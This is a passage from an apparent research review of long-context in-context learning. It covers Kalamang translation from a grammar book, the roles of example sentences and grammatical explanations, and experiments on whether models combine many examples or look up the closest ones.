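| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 42.2 | 39.7 |

The no-book column gives the score a strictly isolated step would get. On this task, that step loses about 30 to 45 points, which leaves it close to the score for shared letters. The model has to learn new words and word forms here, not just a list of labels, and an isolated step can't get them without the book.

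Half the book gives most of the benefit. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 36.9 points from the first half and 4.2 from the rest. Of the seven models with scores for both lengths, three improved with the full book, three got worse by two to three points, and MiniMax's own model stayed level. The declines fit the earlier finding that some models handle very long prompts poorly. In the other direction, translating into English, Qwen-Long's BLEURT score rose from 30.1 without the book to 53.1 with half of it, then fell to 32.2 with all of it.

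The label "full book" may be misleading. MiniMax's prompts have about 81,000 tokens in the half-book condition and 133,000 in the full-book condition, while Aycock and colleagues put the whole book at over 200,000. The 52,000-token difference between the two prompts almost exactly matches the difference between the medium and long excerpts that Tanzer and colleagues prepared. MiniMax also writes that the model learns from "parts of a grammar book". If the two conditions are these two excerpts, the models achieved their scores with only the most useful chapters. The longer prompt still doesn't fit into GPT-4o's 128,000-token window, which explains the missing score in the table.

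Even the half-book prompt exceeds the limit of roughly 50,000 tokens that Belcak and colleagues set for a short context, so these scores don't show whether a few well-chosen pages would have been enough. Aycock and colleagues attribute almost all of the improvement to the book's example sentences, which make up less than a fifth of its words, so a much shorter prompt might be enough.

The models have probably not caught up with Tanzer at translating into English. Meta reports chrF scores of 46.4 for Llama 4 Maverick with half the book and 46.7 with the full book, about two points above the best model of 2023 and five below Tanzer. MiniMax used BLEURT for this direction, so its figures can't be compared with his chrF score. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on BLEURT, scoring 63.1 with the full book and 32.0 with no book.

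No developer appears to have published an MTOB score for a leading model released in 2026. Researchers still use the benchmark, but mostly with small models. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, a handful of dictionary entries, parallel sentences and grammar passages for each sentence it had to translate. It scored 25.6 chrF from English to Kalamang. They then trained it on eleven other languages with similar prompts, rewarding each translation according to its chrF, and its Kalamang score rose to 34.6. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same languages raised the score only to 28.6.

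So training can improve a model's ability to use reference material, even for a language the training didn't include. Some of the gain may come from learning to write text that scores well on chrF, since chrF was both the training reward and the test metric. At 34.6, the model still scores well below the larger ones in the table. It is much smaller and was given far less of the book, and the result doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each.

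*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) also tests translation of Kalamang. It includes 20 multiple-choice questions on translating Kalamang or Zhuang, a language of southern China, from a vocabulary book. Human experts who could search the document answered 75% of these questions correctly, in a median time of 5.4 minutes. Belcak and colleagues tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on all 503 questions in the benchmark. Picking one of four translations is much easier than producing one, because looking up a few words may rule out the wrong options, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can write a Kalamang sentence.

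### How much the scores can bear

Fifty sentences per direction is a small sample. If we guess that sentence scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 50 has a standard error of 20/√50, or about 2.8 points, and a 95% margin of about 5.5 points either way. The gap between no book and half a book is far outside that margin, but most differences between the stronger models, and most between half a book and the full book, are within it. Aycock and colleagues also cite a finding that two systems must differ by about three chrF points before 90% of people agree on which is better.

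The test sentences are also short and easy. To show this, Aycock and colleagues used Google Translate to put the English side of the test into four major European languages, then had Gemini 1.5 Flash translate the results back into English without any help. It scored 67.1 chrF++ from German, while its best score from Kalamang in any setting was 46.6. Using machine-translated German probably raises the score, since such sentences tend to follow the English closely. Even so, the gap suggests that a model that has learned Kalamang from the book is still far from competent in it.

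The human score of 57.0 is weak evidence of what people in general could achieve, because it comes from one person, Tanzer. He looked things up as he went and, as Aycock and colleagues note, could pick up words from earlier test sentences, while the model starts afresh with each sentence. But Tanzer had spent only about ten hours with the book, which Visser wrote for linguists rather than learners. A beginners' course might have helped him more, and perhaps the models too. A comparison with fluent speakers would be more informative, but Aycock and colleagues considered recruiting any infeasible.

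Models may by now have seen the material in training, which is the most serious doubt about any new result. Visser's dictionary, which contains the test sentences, has been online since November 2020. Her grammar is free to copy, and anyone can download its source files. Aycock and colleagues printed seven of the test sentences with their translations, whereas *SIEVE* withholds its examples to avoid leaking the benchmark.

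MiniMax suspects that its competitors trained on Kalamang. It found very little Kalamang-related text in its own training data, and its model had the lowest no-book score into Kalamang, 6.0 compared with up to 20.2 for the others. MiniMax has an interest in this explanation, because its model comes first when models are ranked by points gained from the book instead of by final score. The company's own results are also evidence against this explanation. From Kalamang to English, all six models scored between 30 and 34 BLEURT without the book, and MiniMax's model had the second-highest score. Models that had learned much Kalamang in training should have had an advantage there. The differences into Kalamang could have a simpler cause, such as whether a model that doesn't know the language guesses at an Indonesian-looking sentence or writes something else.

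Aycock and colleagues have a good argument that leakage doesn't matter much for the models of 2024, because those models could barely translate without the book, whatever their training data contained. The argument is weaker for small differences between models. A model trained on the grammar might be unable to recall it unaided but still use it better when it appears in the prompt. The argument also doesn't carry over to models trained since. A test of a 2026 model would need its own no-book run. If that score were high, an isolated step would lose less on Kalamang, but only because the model had already learned the language in training.

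## Does the model learn from the grammar or from the example sentences?

The model learns mostly from the example sentences, largely because of the words in them. Aycock and colleagues split the Kalamang book into its example sentences and its grammatical explanations and gave Gemini 1.5 Flash each part separately. Without the explanations, the model translated into English as well as with the whole book, and into Kalamang slightly worse. Without the example sentences, it lost 7 to 12 points. Experiments on other languages mostly agree, though in one the grammar seems to matter more. This matters for isolated steps because a program can look up sentences one at a time, whereas applying a rule may require passages from several chapters.

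### What each part of the book offers

One paragraph of the grammar deals with the endings *-et* and *-at*. The first makes a word for a person, so *leng* ("village") becomes *lenget* ("villager"). The second is the object ending from the earlier examples. An example follows, with a line called a gloss that gives the meaning of each part of each word:

| Kalamang | ma | sontum | leng-et=at | merengguen |
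| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gloss | he or she | person | village + person ending + object ending | gather |

The translation underneath is "He gathered the village people." A model can pick up a few words and a word order from this example. It can also learn from the explanation that *-at* goes on the last word of the object phrase, and that endings of its type always come after endings like *-et*. Someone who understands both rules can build words that don't appear in any example.

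The two parts overlap somewhat. The explanations give Kalamang words with their meanings, as this one does with *leng*, so they also teach some vocabulary.

### Testing the parts separately

Aycock and colleagues translated all 100 test sentences in both directions. The table gives Gemini 1.5 Flash's chrF++ scores and the length of each prompt in words, counting punctuation.

| Material in the prompt | Words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
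| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Explanations from the book | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples as the book prints them | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Example sentences, tidied up, no glosses | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Example sentences, tidied up, with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| A few example sentences retrieved for each word | 850 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

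The explanations alone roughly doubled the scores, but a word list a ninth as long worked just as well for translation into English and better for translation into Kalamang. The explanations raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, only from 2.7 to 3.3 into Kalamang and from 12.5 to 14.3 into English.

Adding the explanations to the examples made no difference for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the model scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples as printed, but only 0.7 points higher than with the tidied examples with glosses. The average over 100 sentences has a margin of error of about four points, by the same rough estimate as for 50 sentences, so the 3.6-point gain could be chance.

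Aycock and colleagues attribute the gain to vocabulary. The whole book contains 46% of the distinct Kalamang words in the test sentences, and the example sentences contain 41%. Across 17 kinds of prompt, the share of test words in the prompt accounted for 84% of the variation in scores into Kalamang and 87% into English. With the whole book, the model scored about as well as the book's vocabulary would predict.

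Vocabulary can't be the full explanation. The tidied sentences without glosses contain slightly more of the Kalamang test words than the whole book does, yet translation into Kalamang scored 7.8 points lower with them. Adding glosses recovered most of that difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, glosses raised the score into Kalamang from 7.3 to 20.3. A gloss analyzes a sentence's grammar word by word, so these models may well use grammar when it is attached to a sentence in this way. But a gloss also gives each word's meaning, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

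The same problem affects the comparisons with more material in the prompt. With the word list added, the whole book beat the example sentences by 3.6 points when translating into Kalamang and by 4.9 when translating into English. With the 400 separate parallel sentences added as well, the book was 3.0 points ahead into Kalamang and 0.5 behind into English. In both comparisons the book included glosses and the example sentences didn't, so its lead when translating into Kalamang may have little to do with the explanations.

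### Nepali and Guarani

Aycock and colleagues also tried grammars of Nepali and Guarani, languages the models already knew to some extent. This test had 1,012 sentences, so small differences were more meaningful.

| Material in the prompt | Into Nepali | From Nepali | Into Guarani | From Guarani |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.5 | 65.2 | 26.6 | 41.3 |
| Explanations | 41.8 | 64.5 | 19.3 | 34.5 |
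| Examples from the book | 42.5 | 64.9 | 25.8 | 41.8 |
| Whole book | 42.6 | 64.4 | 22.2 | 38.7 |
| Retrieved parallel sentences | 43.2 | 64.9 | 29.2 | 43.1 |

The Nepali grammar, which is fairly short, hardly changed Gemini's scores compared with giving it no material. The explanations in the Guarani book lowered scores by about seven points in each translation direction. The book's example sentences alone changed them by no more than a point, and the whole book gave scores in between. Short prompts of retrieved sentences scored best or nearly best in every column, but these sentences came from a separate collection in the same style as the test, which gives them an advantage over the book.

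For a language like Nepali, then, a strictly isolated step would lose almost nothing by never seeing the grammar.

### Training a small model on the sentences

A long prompt may not be necessary. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, a specialised translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's example sentences, which took about an hour on a single graphics processor. They never trained a model on the book's explanations, so this experiment doesn't measure how much the explanations help.

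| Training or prompting | Into Kalamang | Into English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NLLB, trained on the book's sentences | 34.2 | 28.6 |
| Gemini, same sentences in the prompt | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| NLLB, trained on those and 400 more | 38.7 | 36.9 |
| Gemini, same larger set in the prompt | 33.4 | 38.5 |
| Gemini, trained on the book's sentences | 20.2 | 19.3 |

The small model matched Gemini, which had the whole book in its prompt, at translating into Kalamang, but was nearly six points behind at translating into English. Fine-tuning Gemini worked much worse than putting the same sentences in its prompt. Aycock and colleagues suggest this may be because Google had already trained it extensively to follow instructions. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it was fine-tuned and also had the glossed sentences in its prompt, scoring 28.8 into Kalamang and 33.1 into English.

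The type of model seems to matter more than the number of sentences. NLLB had already learned to translate between some 200 languages before it was trained on Kalamang. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained mT5-small, a small general model without that background, on 3,520 parallel sentences in Manchu and English, and it translated extremely badly. They then had a large model translate 42,240 Manchu sentences with reference material in its prompt, and added the output to the training data. With the extra data, the small model matched Llama 3 70B, which needs a prompt full of dictionary entries and examples for every sentence.

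### Tasks where grammatical information helped

Translation may be the wrong test of a grammar book, because a book for linguists explains how sentences are built and mostly takes vocabulary for granted. Aycock and colleagues therefore tried two tasks that depend more directly on grammar.

In one test, Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled version, with two neighbouring words swapped, two random words swapped, or all the words shuffled. Guessing would score about 50%. When only neighbouring words were swapped, every kind of material improved accuracy by about seven points over no material. Across the three kinds of scrambling, the example sentences matched the whole book or beat it by up to five points.

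A different kind of grammatical text did help. The Grambank database records features of languages in a fixed format, such as whether a language has a definite article (English does, Kalamang doesn't). Aycock and colleagues turned its entries for the two languages into a prompt. Combining this prompt with the book's examples gave the best overall results, up to three points above the examples alone and eight above the whole book.

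In the other task, Gemini had to write glosses for 97 sentences. It labelled 45.4% of the word parts correctly with the book's examples, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. Adding the Grambank text to the examples raised the figure to 46.1%, slightly above the 45.2% of the best purpose-built model. But the test contains only 447 words, so the gain of 0.7 points amounts to a few word parts.

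Aycock and colleagues conclude that models can use grammar if the task calls for it and the information comes in a suitable form, but the evidence that the form matters is thin. The evidence is clearer that adding the book's own prose to the examples didn't help on either task and often made results worse. The Grambank prompt is also not an easy solution for isolated steps, because it runs to 68,000 words, with a long general explanation for each feature.

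### Manchu, one material at a time

Manchu, a critically endangered language of northeast China, has good dictionaries because it was an official language of the Qing dynasty. Pei and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 337 Manchu sentences into English. They added materials to the prompt one after another and kept the best version at each stage. Besides chrF, the table gives SBERT, a score that compares the meaning of the translation with that of the reference.

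| Material in the prompt | chrF | SBERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence alone | 21.9 | 34.2 |
| + words split into stems and endings | 21.7 | 33.5 |
| + dictionary entries for the stems | 31.8 | 58.9 |
| + short explanations of the endings | 32.9 | 59.8 |
| + common phrases | 32.7 | 61.1 |
| + the ten parallel sentences most like the input | 33.7 | 61.4 |
| + grammar passages with their examples | 33.8 | 60.4 |

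Most of the improvement came from the dictionary. Adding similar parallel sentences to it raised the score by one chrF point, and adding ten random ones raised it by only 0.2. Parallel sentences look much less important here than in the Kalamang results, but the findings are consistent, because the example sentences in the Kalamang prompts were often the only source of vocabulary, while here the model already had a dictionary.

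Pei and colleagues paired 26 grammatical features with the relevant passages of two grammar books, and a program inserted those that applied to each sentence. So the weak result doesn't come from burying the right rule in hundreds of pages. They also asked GPT-4o to annotate each word's grammar before translating, which lowered the score slightly because it made mistakes along the way. The prompt already contained some grammar, though, in its short explanations of endings, which had added about a point. The test also covered only translation from Manchu into English, which never requires the model to produce a correct Manchu form.

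To check how much the models already knew, Pei and colleagues enciphered the Manchu text by replacing each vowel with the next vowel and each consonant with the next consonant, so that *amban* became *encep*. They changed the dictionary and parallel sentences in the same way. Most models did only slightly worse, so they relied mainly on the prompt. DeepSeek-V3, which scored highest on real Manchu, dropped more, probably because its Chinese training data included some Manchu. The same cipher would help with any new test on Kalamang, where leakage into the training data is a growing worry.

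### A study in which the grammar seemed to help

Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Back to School*, gave GPT-4 Turbo entire grammar books for 16 languages, Kalamang among them. For each word of the sentence, they also put the two closest dictionary entries and two parallel sentences with a similar word in the prompt. These are the chrF++ scores for Kalamang:

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
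| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Dictionary entries | 27.1 | 18.7 |
| Dictionary entries and parallel sentences | 41.9 | 27.6 |
| The same plus the grammar book | 37.3 | 34.8 |

The book raised the score for translation into English by 7.2 points and lowered the score for translation into Kalamang by 4.6. Of the four prompts, the one with the grammar scored best for six of the 16 languages when translating into English, and for three when translating from English. Natugu, spoken in the Solomon Islands, gained the most, with its score into English rising from 9.9 to 23.7.

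This result may not contradict Aycock and colleagues, because Hus and Anastasopoulos never separated the explanations from the example sentences. The retrieved sentences in their Kalamang prompts came from a set of only about 375, and the book added over a thousand more. New vocabulary and new sentences could therefore explain the whole gain. The results of Aycock and colleagues support that reading. When their prompt already contained the word list and the 400 separate sentences, replacing the book's sentences with the whole book changed the score for translation into English from 46.6 to 46.1.

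The two studies also disagree about which translation direction benefits. Aycock and colleagues found a possible benefit from explanations only into Kalamang, while Hus and Anastasopoulos found a benefit from the book only into English. If the gains came from the rules themselves, we would expect the studies to agree more. In both studies, though, a short prompt of retrieved material beat a prompt containing the book by four to five points for translation into Kalamang.

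Hus and Anastasopoulos suggest that grammars are most useful for languages with fewer than a thousand parallel sentences online. For six better-documented languages, GPT-4 Turbo translated best into English when it was given no reference material. Their test may somewhat understate how useful grammars are, because most of the books were scans with garbled tables and stray page numbers, while the Kalamang book was a clean copy.

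Automatic scores also drop more for wrong words than for wrong grammar. With the sentence about the villagers as the reference, a translation that leaves off the object ending *-at* scores 77.5 chrF++, and one that puts the verb in its English position scores 78.3. A translation with perfect grammar but the verb *koraru* ("bite") instead of "gather" scores 63.2. A model that learned some grammar from the explanations would therefore gain less in score than one that learned a few more words.

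### Up to a million tokens of Javanese and Sundanese

If the example sentences are what helps, adding more should help more, and Salim and colleagues found that it does, but only up to a point. They filled the prompts of their two small models with four kinds of text: web pages in the target language, machine-translated instructions with answers in the target language, parallel sentences paired with English, and parallel sentences paired with Indonesian. The table shows how much each kind raised the chrF++ score (0 to 100) for Javanese at the length that worked best for it.

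| Text in the prompt | Qwen, into Javanese | Qwen, into English | Nemotron, into Javanese | Nemotron, into English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Instructions and answers | 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Parallel, with English | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Parallel, with Indonesian | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

For Sundanese, parallel sentences added between 2.1 and 4.3 points. These gains are much smaller than those on Kalamang, but the models already knew both languages, scoring 30 to 49 with no examples. Choosing the best length after seeing the results also makes the gains look a little larger than they are.

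Salim and colleagues describe the instruction data as comparable to parallel sentences, even though it contains no translations. That holds for Nemotron, and for Qwen when translating into English. When Qwen translated into Javanese, the instruction data raised its score by only half a point. A model that already knows a language fairly well can apparently improve by reading more of it, but translated pairs seem to help when the model has to produce the language. Using Indonesian, which is closer to both languages than English is, made little difference.

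The gains in this experiment began to level off at 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, or roughly 130 to 500 sentence pairs, since about eight pairs fit in 1,000 tokens. Nemotron did best with 65,000 tokens or fewer, while Qwen usually peaked at 131,000 or 262,000, although the extra text added little by then. Salim and colleagues took either the first examples in the file or random ones, with no measurable difference, so the results don't show how many retrieved sentences would have been enough.

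### What an isolated step can look up

Retrieved sentences are the best case for arrangement (b), in which the step receives only passages that another step chose. With a retrieved prompt of about 850 words, less than 1% of the book's length, the model scored 4.5 points higher than with the whole book when translating into Kalamang and one point lower when translating into English. By these scores, a step loses very little by having this prompt instead of the whole book.

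The translations themselves look a bit worse than that. Aycock and colleagues compared seven of the English translations by eye and found that retrieved sentences tended to produce the right words but the wrong overall meaning, whereas the whole book or all its examples more often produced a correct translation. Seven is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because a program that looks for sentences sharing a word with the input will find vocabulary but will find an example of the same construction only by luck.

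Rules are harder to retrieve, especially when translating into the unfamiliar language. Pei and colleagues could look up the right passage because the endings were visible in the Manchu sentence. An English sentence about gathering villagers contains nothing that resembles *-at*, so the step would need the information that Kalamang marks objects before it could search for how. It would then need the passages on forming *lenget*, marking objects, ordering the endings and placing the verb, all at once. Such information is spread widely across the grammar, and the paragraph on endings quoted above refers the reader to two other chapters for details. A step that runs its own searches, as in arrangement (c), could follow those references, but one that receives a single batch of similar passages probably couldn't.

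So far this difficulty has made little difference, because the models given every chapter at once didn't gain much from the rules either. All the models given grammar books in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. If newer ones can apply a rule from one chapter to a word from another, reasoning over the full context will have a larger advantage over isolated steps than these scores suggest.

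## Does the model combine the examples or look up the closest ones?

A model that sorts short texts into categories relies mostly on the few examples closest to the new text. In one comparison, a small model with room for only about a hundred examples, chosen for similarity to each query, matched or beat a long-context version given up to 2,000 random examples on four of five datasets. In mathematics, summarization and most puzzles, removing the closest examples does no more harm than removing the most distant ones. The model may be combining all the examples in these tasks, or it may be learning little from any of them. Whether it combines examples or looks up the closest ones matters for isolated steps, because retrieval can supply a few close examples but not a rule that has to be inferred from thousands.

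### Two hypotheses

A language model takes in earlier text through a mechanism called attention. For each token it processes, the model scores every earlier token for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then adds up the information it has stored for the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights. If sᵢ is the score of item i out of n:

weight of item i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

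Attention can either look up one example or combine many, depending on how the examples score. Suppose, to simplify, that each of 1,000 examples counts as a single item. If one example scores 8 and the others score 0, it gets 75% of the weight, and the model more or less looks up that example. If it scores 4 instead, it gets only 5%, and the result is close to an average over the whole set.

Under the look-up hypothesis, a model given the message "My card disappeared at the gym" attends to a few earlier messages about missing cards and copies their label. Under the combining hypothesis, the model uses the whole set to infer where the bank draws the line between "lost or stolen card" and "card not working", and each example affects how the model interprets the others. Bertsch and colleagues favour the look-up hypothesis. Other researchers have suggested that the model compresses the examples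 into one internal summary of the task, or that reading examples works much like training on them. But their studies mostly used simple tasks and fewer than ten examples, so they provide little evidence about prompts with thousands.

### Cutting the links between examples

If the model only looks things up, the examples shouldn't need to attend to each other much. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by blocking most of the attention between examples, without retraining the model:

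1. They divided the examples in the prompt into blocks of b examples each, in the order in which they appeared.
2. They let each example attend only to earlier examples in its own block, to the two blocks just before it, and to the first block in the prompt.
3. They let the query attend to every example, as usual.
4. They compared the accuracy with that of ordinary attention over the same examples.

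With 500 examples in blocks of 50, an example in block 8 can attend to blocks 1, 6 and 7 and to the earlier part of block 8, but not to blocks 2 to 5. Block 1 is included because models tend to put a lot of weight on the start of a text, whatever it contains (researchers call this an attention sink), and often break down if they lose access to it.

The table shows how the 80,000-token version of Llama-2 performed on Banking-77, with 500 examples in blocks of 50, as the researchers restored links one at a time.

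| What each example can attend to | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Its own block | 18.7 |
| Its own block and the one before | 51.2 |
| Its own block and the first block | 62.2 |
| Its own block, the one before and the first block | 75.1 |
| Its own block, the two before and the first block | 77.5 |
| All earlier examples | 80.0 |

With the pattern in the second-to-last row, the model loses only 2.5 points compared with full attention. Bertsch and colleagues then varied the block size, using the 32,000-token version of the model. Blocks of 50 examples recovered 95% of the full accuracy on Banking-77, and the other datasets needed blocks of a similar size. With fewer than ten per block, accuracy was near zero.

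The researchers also held the block size fixed and changed the number of blocks. When blocks were very small, using many gave lower accuracy than using one. With about ten or more examples per block, adding blocks raised accuracy sharply, even though each example was still processed alongside only the others in its block. They conclude that an example must be processed with some others to be useful, and that beyond this the model gains from having more examples to choose from, not from a better overall picture of the task.

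*Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, repeats the comparison on five datasets. Average accuracy was 84% with full attention and 82% when each block could attend to the first block and the two preceding blocks. It fell to 27% when each block could attend only to the first block and itself, and to 9% when it could attend only to itself. These drops are steeper than in the table above, perhaps because the prompts were longer and the model was a different version of Llama-2, but the pattern is the same.

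Zou and colleagues object that the test covers only classification and may favour block attention by giving the model access to more examples. The second objection applies to the comparison of one block with many, where the number of examples differs by design, but not to the table, where every row uses the same 500 examples.

There are two other reasons for caution. First, "blocks of 50" understates how much context each example has. Counting the first block and the two before its own, the last example in a block can attend to up to 199 others, or about 5,500 tokens of Banking-77 messages. Second, information can travel further than the attention pattern suggests, because the model has many layers. In one layer, block 8 takes in information from block 6, which took in information from block 4 in the layer below. After a few layers, information from the whole prompt could have reached the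 last block. In the follow-up study, accuracy collapsed when this chain was cut by letting each example attend only to the first block and its own. That may have happened because the model wasn't trained to work with such gaps, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the model combines examples to some extent.

### Sorting the examples by label

The effect of example order is also evidence against pure look-up. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped the examples in the prompt by label, the 32,000-token model's accuracy on Clinic-150 dropped by 25.7 points at 1,169 examples, from about 84% to about 59%. With only a few examples, grouping made little difference, because few labels occurred more than once.

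If the model only looked up the closest examples, sorting the prompt by label should do little harm, since the same examples are still there. The researchers infer that examples become more useful when they are near examples with different labels, and that this works only over short distances. That fits the block experiment, in which each example needed some neighbours but not the whole set. Another possible cause is that models often give more weight to the end of a prompt. In a sorted prompt, the last hundred examples cover only about a dozen of the 151 labels, so this bias would make the model pick those labels too often. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but under either one, a prompt for an isolated step should mix the labels.

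### Why the block experiment doesn't settle the matter for isolated steps

In the block experiment, the query still attends to the model's internal states for all 500 examples, so the result doesn't show that a step with a small part of the archive would do as well. If ten isolated steps each read 50 examples and an eleventh answered the query, the eleventh would have ten written messages instead of those states, because isolated steps pass each other only text.

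The experiment narrows down where the loss would come from. If examples hardly depend on each other, an isolated step does worse mainly when its prompt lacks the useful examples. Tests that include only some of the examples in the prompt can measure that effect.

### Retrieved against random examples

Models can look up answers in a prompt. When Bertsch and colleagues included the test messages and their labels among the examples, the two long-window versions of Llama-2 gave the right label about 98% of the time with 250 examples in the prompt. Real queries rarely have an exact match, so they also used BM25, the word-matching program introduced earlier, to pick the most similar examples for each query.

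On Banking-77, where retrieval helped most, one retrieved example raised accuracy by 51.5 points over one random example. With 1,500 examples, the advantage fell to 4.9 points. On TREC, it was 1.8 points with 2,000 examples. Both hypotheses predict a small advantage with this many examples. The 1,500 random examples include about 19 for each label, so a model that looks up the closest ones is likely to find one that resembles the query. A model that combines examples could have worked out the rule from 1,500 of any kind.

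Results with a small window tell the two apart better. The table gives each model's best accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | 4,000-token window, retrieved | 80,000-token window, random | 80,000-token window, retrieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC | 90.8 | 90.0 | 94.3 |
| TREC, finer labels | 78.8 | 77.2 | 83.9 |
| NLU | 90.0 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| Banking-77 | 93.2 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Clinic-150 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 93.8 |

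The original Llama-2, which has room for about 100 Banking-77 examples, scored 56.4% with random examples and 93.2% when BM25 chose them. The long-window version scored 88.1% with random examples, about five points below the original with retrieval. That gap isn't purely the effect of retrieval, because the two models differ.

The model couldn't have formed a rule covering all 77 labels from 100 examples that mostly resemble the query. It may still have done more than copy the nearest label, because the retrieved examples probably carry several easily confused labels that it can compare. Accuracy also kept rising slowly as the researchers added examples, even after BM25 had run out of messages that shared a significant word with the query and was filling the prompt with random ones.

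BM25 searched the whole training set for every query, up to 19,286 examples for NLU, while the long-window model with random examples had at most 2,000. Some of retrieval's advantage therefore comes from having a larger pool to draw on. This suits an isolated step, since a simple program can search a pool of any size and people can check what it picked. But the step depends on having that pool and on words being a good guide to which examples matter. They weren't much of a guide in the summarising task, where retrieved dialogues gave slightly worse summaries than random ones when the long-window version had the whole window to fill (BERTScores of 80.7 and 81.2 respectively).

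A stronger model narrows the gap between the methods further. Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with a pool of 2,400 Banking-77 examples, or 90,000 tokens. They compared three prompts: the whole pool, the 30% of examples most similar to the query, and the 30% of blocks most similar to the query. Each block held 50 randomly grouped examples that the model had processed in advance.

| Dataset | Whole pool | Closest 30% of examples | Closest 30% of blocks |
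| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC | 96 | 95 | 95 |
| TREC, finer labels | 88 | 89 | 88 |
| Banking-77 | 91 | 90 | 89 |
| Clinic-150 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| NLU | 89 | 90 | 88 |

Here the query doesn't attend to the rest of the pool, and accuracy barely changes. The middle column resembles arrangement (b), in which another step selects the input to the answering step. In the last column, the selected blocks attended to unselected neighbours while the model was processing them, so they may contain information from examples that the query never attends to.

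The study doesn't show that choosing close examples kept accuracy up, because it has no test with a random 30% of the examples. On Banking-77, 30% is 720 examples, about the number at which the older Llama-2 model's accuracy levelled off with random examples, so a random selection would probably have done nearly as well.

### The sample learning ratio

To extend the question beyond classification, Zou and colleagues measured which examples a model would miss. They ranked the examples by likeness to the query, again with BM25, and made two versions of each prompt. One lacked the 10% of examples least like the query and the other lacked the 10% most like it. They ran both at seven prompt lengths, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, and averaged the ratio of the scores:

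sample learning ratio = average over the seven lengths of (score without the least similar 10%) / (score without the most similar 10%)

Suppose that at one length a model scores 80% without the least similar examples and 64% without the most similar. The ratio is 80/64 = 1.25, so the most similar examples helped much more than the least similar ones. If the scores on a mathematics task are 51% and 50%, the ratio is 1.02, so it makes almost no difference which examples are removed.

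The ratios were clearly raised in all six models tested for the classification tasks and for the shape-naming puzzle, which resembles classification. The ratio was lower for DialogRE, in which the model identifies how people in dialogues from the television series *Friends* are related. For the other tasks it was close to 1. The researchers used these ratios to divide their benchmark into the similar-sample and all-sample tasks described earlier. They left out translation because models differ too much in which languages they know, so the results don't cover cases like Kalamang.

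A high ratio might arise only because removing the closest examples removes the right label from the prompt. A 64,000-token prompt holds about 2,700 Banking-77 examples, or 35 per label. The closest 10%, or 270 examples, could therefore include every example with the right label. Zou and colleagues tested this by replacing the closest examples with distant ones that had the same labels. Accuracy still fell more in classification than in other tasks, though less than when they removed the examples without replacing them. So the missing labels explain some of the drop, but similarity to the query also matters. The pattern was the same when they measured similarity by meaning, using a trained model instead of BM25.

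They also tried keeping only the closest 10% of the examples. On Banking-77 and Clinic-150, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B did almost as well with this tenth as with the full set, and at 64,000 tokens the difference disappeared. Removing the closest 10% and keeping the rest made both models significantly worse at every length. An isolated step that sorts messages can therefore use about 6,400 tokens of the right examples in place of 64,000 tokens of mixed ones.

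### A ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the model combines everything

Zou and colleagues take a ratio near 1 as a sign that the model has to understand all the examples together, but the same ratio can have other causes.

- The model may ignore the examples. If it solves 70% of the problems with or without them, both versions of the prompt give 70%, and the ratio is exactly 1.
- Any few examples may be enough, for instance if they only show how to lay out the answer. Removing a tenth of them then changes nothing.
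- BM25 may be looking for the wrong kind of likeness, since similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar method, as in the geometry problems described earlier. The model might still be looking up examples with the same method, which are scattered across both the "similar" and the "dissimilar" end of the ranking.

The researchers' own comparison of new and repeated examples, mentioned earlier, shows that the first two possibilities are real. For Llama-3.1-70B, they calculated how much worse the model did with the repeats:

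global context index = average over six lengths of (1 − score with repeats / score with new examples)

If a model scores 50% with new examples and 45% with repeats, the index at that length is 0.10. The index was around zero for the ARC science questions and for putting words in alphabetical order, so new examples helped about as much as repeats. Yet the harder ARC set and the alphabetical-order task had counted as all-sample tasks under the ratio. On multiple-choice questions in advanced science (GPQA), new examples helped only if they came with explanations. Scores for mathematics, news summaries and closing brackets in the right order were lower with repeats.

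Zou and colleagues removed the harder ARC set and word sorting, and kept nine "strong" all-sample tasks, which are the most likely to show the model combining examples. The table shows average scores on these nine tasks.

| Model | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 | 65.2 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45.5 | 49.1 | 49.8 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 47.4 | 50.7 | 48.6 | 48.7 |

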